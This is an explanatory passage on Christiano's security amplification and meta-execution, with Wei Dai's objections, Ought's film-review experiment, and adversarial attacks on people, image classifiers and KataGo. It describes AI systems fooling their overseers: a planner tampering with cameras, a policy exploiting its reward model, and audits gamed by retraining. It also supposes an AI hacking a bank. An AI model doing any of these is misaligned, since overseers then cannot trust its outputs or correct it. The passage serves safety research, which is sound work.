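Christiano wanted to measure how hard policies are to attack because he hoped to find a procedure for security amplification, which means using one policy to build another that is significantly harder to attack. In particular, he wanted to remove the human weaknesses that AI systems inherit when developers train them to imitate people or win their approval. He also hoped that security amplification would let developers use a weak but trustworthy policy to score the results of a very wide search. Without it, such a search is likely to find results that the policy wrongly scores highly.

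### Optimisers that attack by accident

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. A planning algorithm looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. A plan that fools the viewer can score as well as a plan that works, even though nobody designed the planner to deceive anyone. The planner searches for inputs that a human judge will rate highly, much as PGD searches for images that a classifier will mislabel.

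*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) extended this worry to AI systems that supervise or score other systems. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers train a reward model to predict their ratings and then train the main system to score well on it. In effect, the main system attacks the reward model for as long as this training lasts. Reward models for language often give high scores to gibberish, so developers have to penalise the main system for straying too far from its original way of writing.

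The table gives FAR.AI's subjective ratings of this risk for several uses of a helper system. "Incentive" means what the main system gains by fooling the helper.

| What the helper does | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores outputs during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work that is too hard for them | Medium | High | High |
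| Provides behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answers questions from copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A developer whose system fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again, and repeated attempts are also a search for a system that passes. This weakens the reason an audit looks safer, which is that the main system isn't trained on its result.

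### Doubling the cost of an attack

In Christiano's statement of the problem, the developer has a policy A that runs in a second and must use it to build a significantly more secure policy A⁺, which is allowed a day to run. "Significantly" means that each amplification step should multiply the difficulty of an attack. If attacking the original policy takes one hour, twenty steps that each double the time raise it to 1,048,576 hours, or about 120 years of continuous work, while twenty steps that each add an hour raise it to 21 hours.

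Taking a majority vote among several copies of A does not achieve this. Voting helps with random failures. If three copies each fail independently one time in a million, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But a bad input makes a policy fail consistently, so the copies fail together. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a clever argument for sabotage, which would convince ten copies of Christiano if it convinced one.

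Repeating the process also requires keeping it fast. If A⁺ takes a day to do one second of A's work, a further step that used A⁺ in place of A would take 86,400 days, or about 237 years. The developer therefore trains a new, fast model to reproduce A⁺'s behavior and starts the next step from that model. This technique is called distillation, and defensive distillation applied it to image classifiers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar cycle for making systems more capable by combining solutions to easier subproblems. Christiano expected the same mechanism to improve both capability and security, although security amplification doesn't require the policy to become more capable.

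Christiano acknowledged that this process removes only the weaknesses that came from people. Each distillation is a new round of training that can add its own weaknesses, and the model may be unable to represent a secure policy. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to mislead a person and an amplification step doubles that. If a gradient search can fool the distilled network in a minute, the new policy takes only a minute to attack. Image classifiers and Go programs fail on inputs that would not mislead a person, so removing human weaknesses would not have fixed them. Christiano left those failures to other methods, such as adversarial training.

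### Splitting the input between copies

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a possible amplification step. In meta-execution, many copies of a policy answer a question together, and no copy sees the whole input. A program stores the input as a tree of messages, each a short text with pointers to other messages. A copy can follow a pointer, ask another copy a question, or reply. For example, it might receive the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and learn what the bracketed parts contain only by asking about them.

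The attacker controls the input, but the copies decide how to break it up and describe the parts to each other. They try to avoid creating messages that could mislead another copy. The attacker has to overcome those efforts too, and Christiano hoped that this would make attacks much harder.

He tested the idea on an imaginary policy that fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". The amplification step has to protect the policy without discovering the phrase, because it should also work against attackers who are smarter than the defender. Under meta-execution, one copy of the policy sees only that a sentence contains a list of words, and other copies each see a single word. No copy needs to read the phrase, because together they can represent its meaning as a claim that someone lacks a property, where the property is doing an activity and the activity is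 a certain card game.

A copy might still produce the phrase by chance when describing the sentence to another, so Christiano suggested that copies vary their wording at random. If the phrase has three parts and a copy picks each from ten equally good wordings, it produces the exact phrase once in 1,000 times on average. An attacker who repeats the idea 1,000 times in the input then has a 63% chance of making the phrase appear at least once. Christiano accepted that long computations make such accidents likely, but he relied on the rest of the group to withstand an occasional failure by one copy, as it can when failures are random. Varying the wording doesn't help if the phrase is as common as "one more".

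An argument that is more convincing than it should be is a harder case, because someone eventually has to judge whether it is right. Some copies of the policy could each judge one step, while others judge an outline of the steps. If a step is misleading, another round of amplification can break it into smaller ones. But the outline could also be misleading, and so could an outline of how the copies judged it. An argument that stays convincing at every level is a fixed point, because further rounds don't change the verdict. If finding such an argument takes 1,000 hours, a policy that initially takes one hour to attack reaches that limit after about ten doublings, and further rounds add no security.

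Christiano had trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument with this property, and he wasn't sure that accepting one would be a mistake, since people would endorse every step of the reasoning. This is some reason to doubt that such arguments exist, but we can't estimate from it how long it would take to find one.

Some judgements can't be broken down, such as an immediate reaction to a thought experiment that the person can't explain. Christiano suggested handling these by asking about many random variations of the question and treating each reaction as evidence rather than as the final answer.

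A reader of Christiano's proposals objected that meta-execution can carry out any computation a computer can, so an attacker might write an input that acts as a program, which the copies would run one harmless-looking step at a time. Limiting what each copy sees could make the program harder to notice. This objection is serious because an attacker needs only the whole system to fail, and protecting every copy doesn't necessarily prevent that. Christiano wrote that a group can behave badly even if all its members behave well, and called this an important open question.

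He later added a note to the original proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but thought meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. Another reader, who searched for later discussion of either idea, found one passing reference in three years.

### A hundred million harmless questions

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano also tried to state mathematically why smaller questions should be safer. He imagined a random process that thinks up questions in all the ways he might, leaving out any deliberately malicious ones. If μ(Q) is the probability that it produces question Q, the question's complexity is

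k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

A question that comes up once in 1,024 (2^10) draws has a complexity of 10 bits. Suppose the simplest question that makes a person misbehave has a complexity of 30 bits. If a group can break every question into pieces below 30 bits, none of its members will see an attack.

Half the time, the random process takes a question it has already thought of and picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If every question has N subquestions, a subquestion Q′ satisfies

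μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that leads to Q′. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. With 16 subquestions per question, Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up at most 1/32 of the sum. Someone who saw only Q′ would then have at most one chance in 32 of guessing the original, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information.

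The smallest questions also have to be safe, and Christiano thought that people could test this. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He guessed that deliberately looking for troublesome questions would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as drawing questions at random, so a team could cover the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that this many random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he did not know where in between attacks would appear. On the scale that cryptographers use, 10⁸ and 10³⁰ are about 27 and 100 bits.

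Even if these guesses are right, an attacker's directed search could find a bad question much faster than random testing would. Gilmer's simpler sphere network almost never failed on random points, but an attacker who knew its formula could pick a point near the right axis. Christiano also expected his definition of complexity to need replacing.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai pointed out that people have skills they can't explain. A translator may be able to translate a French sentence only by reading all of it. If no copy is allowed to see the whole sentence, the group can't use that skill. Christiano accepted this but proposed breaking tasks down anyway, even if the system ends up knowing no French and can only suggest a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, which can answer only the billion or so most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of it could still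 learn French from books or human experts, as a separate step with its own precautions.

Wei Dai replied that understanding a request and being helpful may also be skills of this kind. A group that handles language in small pieces might take an ambiguous request literally without noticing the ambiguity. He gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable system could easily avoid. He mainly wanted the system to be corrigible, meaning that it cooperates with its users and doesn't try to stop them from correcting it. Wei Dai then said he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility.

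Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed more fundamentally about outside sources of information. Dai argued that learning from human experts brings back the original problem. A whole task may contain something that corrupts the expert's judgement, but a system that shows the expert only small pieces can't learn everything the expert knows. He concluded that a system could be safe or perform as well as its competitors, but not both. Christiano answered that any useful but untrustworthy source of information creates this problem, and that each source needs its own solution. He was trying only to match particular training methods, not every ability that an AI could pick up from people.

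That reply limits what Christiano has to prove, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. Smaller pieces limit both what an attacker can show a copy and what the copy can understand, so a step that makes a policy harder to attack may also make it worse at its job. Similarly, a very strong weight penalty made Szegedy's linear digit classifier harder to fool but less accurate.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

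Christiano thought people could test much of this by playing the copies themselves. The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a similar experiment. Experts read film reviews and made a true or false claim about each one. They supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

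Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. With two-level arguments, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, and 10 of the 11 claims it accepted were true. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Under a different rule, accuracy fell to 59% and only 60% of accepted claims were true, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

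Several mistakes support Wei Dai's concern about small pieces. In one, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it used the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Ought didn't test how well the same judges would have done with the whole review or the whole argument, so we can't tell from the experiment whether splitting an argument makes people harder or easier to mislead.

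### How hard people are to fool

Security amplification starts from a person, and Christiano assumed that people are already fairly secure, meaning that other people can't reliably exploit them. Wei Dai suspected that human judgement is sensible only in a small region of possible inputs, surrounded by inputs that lead to bad behaviour. Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, but doubted that comparing people with machine learning systems added much, because the available remedies for the two are so different.

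Experiments with pictures provide the most direct comparison. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. They changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down, so general damage to the picture can't be the full explanation. People with unlimited viewing time generally still saw the original animal or vegetable.

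Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points. They then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the picture showed an omelette. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version that networks favoured more often than chance, by an average of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. With changes of only 2, people in one experiment followed the perturbation 52% of the time, while a network not used to build the attack followed it 85.3% of the time.

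These effects are real but small. People made few mistakes when asked directly what a single picture showed, even with changes of 16. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and networks agreed only weakly on other types of adversarial image, and that their agreement fell almost to chance once the experiment controlled for the choice of images and labels.

Larger changes had a much greater effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, built perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30, equivalent to changing each of the 150,528 values by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. Perturbations built on an ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but those built on an adversarially trained network made them choose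 an animal other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations aimed at a particular wrong animal made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Gaziv and colleagues designed the pictures without using any human responses, so this was a transfer attack that needed no queries to the participants. People were more robust than the networks, but a perturbation only about twice as large typically had the same effect on them.

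It's less clear that the participants behaved badly. If someone alters a picture of a dog until it looks like a cat, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. Bartoldson's group found the same problem at the limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. We can also learn little from the pictures about how well people resist bad arguments or threats, which matter more for supervising an AI. FAR.AI's researchers point to cult members who have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. The experiments do weaken one reason for confidence in people, that an attacker can't compute gradients through a brain. An attacker can use a good enough copy instead, and a reward model is an attempt to copy human judgement.

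### Looking for repeated multiplication

Cryptographers can make a brute-force attack as hard as they like by lengthening the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so twenty extra bits make the search about a million times longer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that attackers broke the DES cipher in 1999 largely because its key was short. Its successor AES, adopted in 2001, is still considered secure in practice.

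None of the experiments described so far has achieved anything similar with a learned policy. Ziegler's adversarial training doubled the contractors' time only once, and AISI's 40-fold difference was between two separate models. RobustBench's figures imply that an attacker who tries one CIFAR-10 image after another needs about 1.8 images to fool Mądry's 2017 image classifier and 3.8 to fool the leading classifier of 2024, which is roughly one doubling in seven years.

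Go programs are a closer test, because their training resembles the amplification cycle. A search improves on the network's moves, the network learns to reproduce the improved moves, and the cycle repeats. This made KataGo superhuman but did not remove its weaknesses. Searching only 32 positions per move stopped the passing adversary, which had taken 20 GPU-days to train, but the ring adversary usually won even when KataGo searched 10 million.

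The computation used for successive attacks on KataGo rose about 110-fold and then by only 65%, to 3,671 GPU-days. If it had risen 110-fold the second time too, it would have exceeded 240,000. Many rounds of amplification and distillation made KataGo very skilled but left it open to an attack that takes little computation. This isn't a direct test of Christiano's proposal, since KataGo's search has access to the whole board and KataGo is trained to win games rather than to remove weaknesses.

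The defender would also need enough computation to multiply the difficulty of an attack repeatedly. In Howe's experiments, the computation needed for an attack grew more slowly than the developer's computation. If it grew with the square root of the developer's computation, doubling it twenty times would require about a trillion times as much training.
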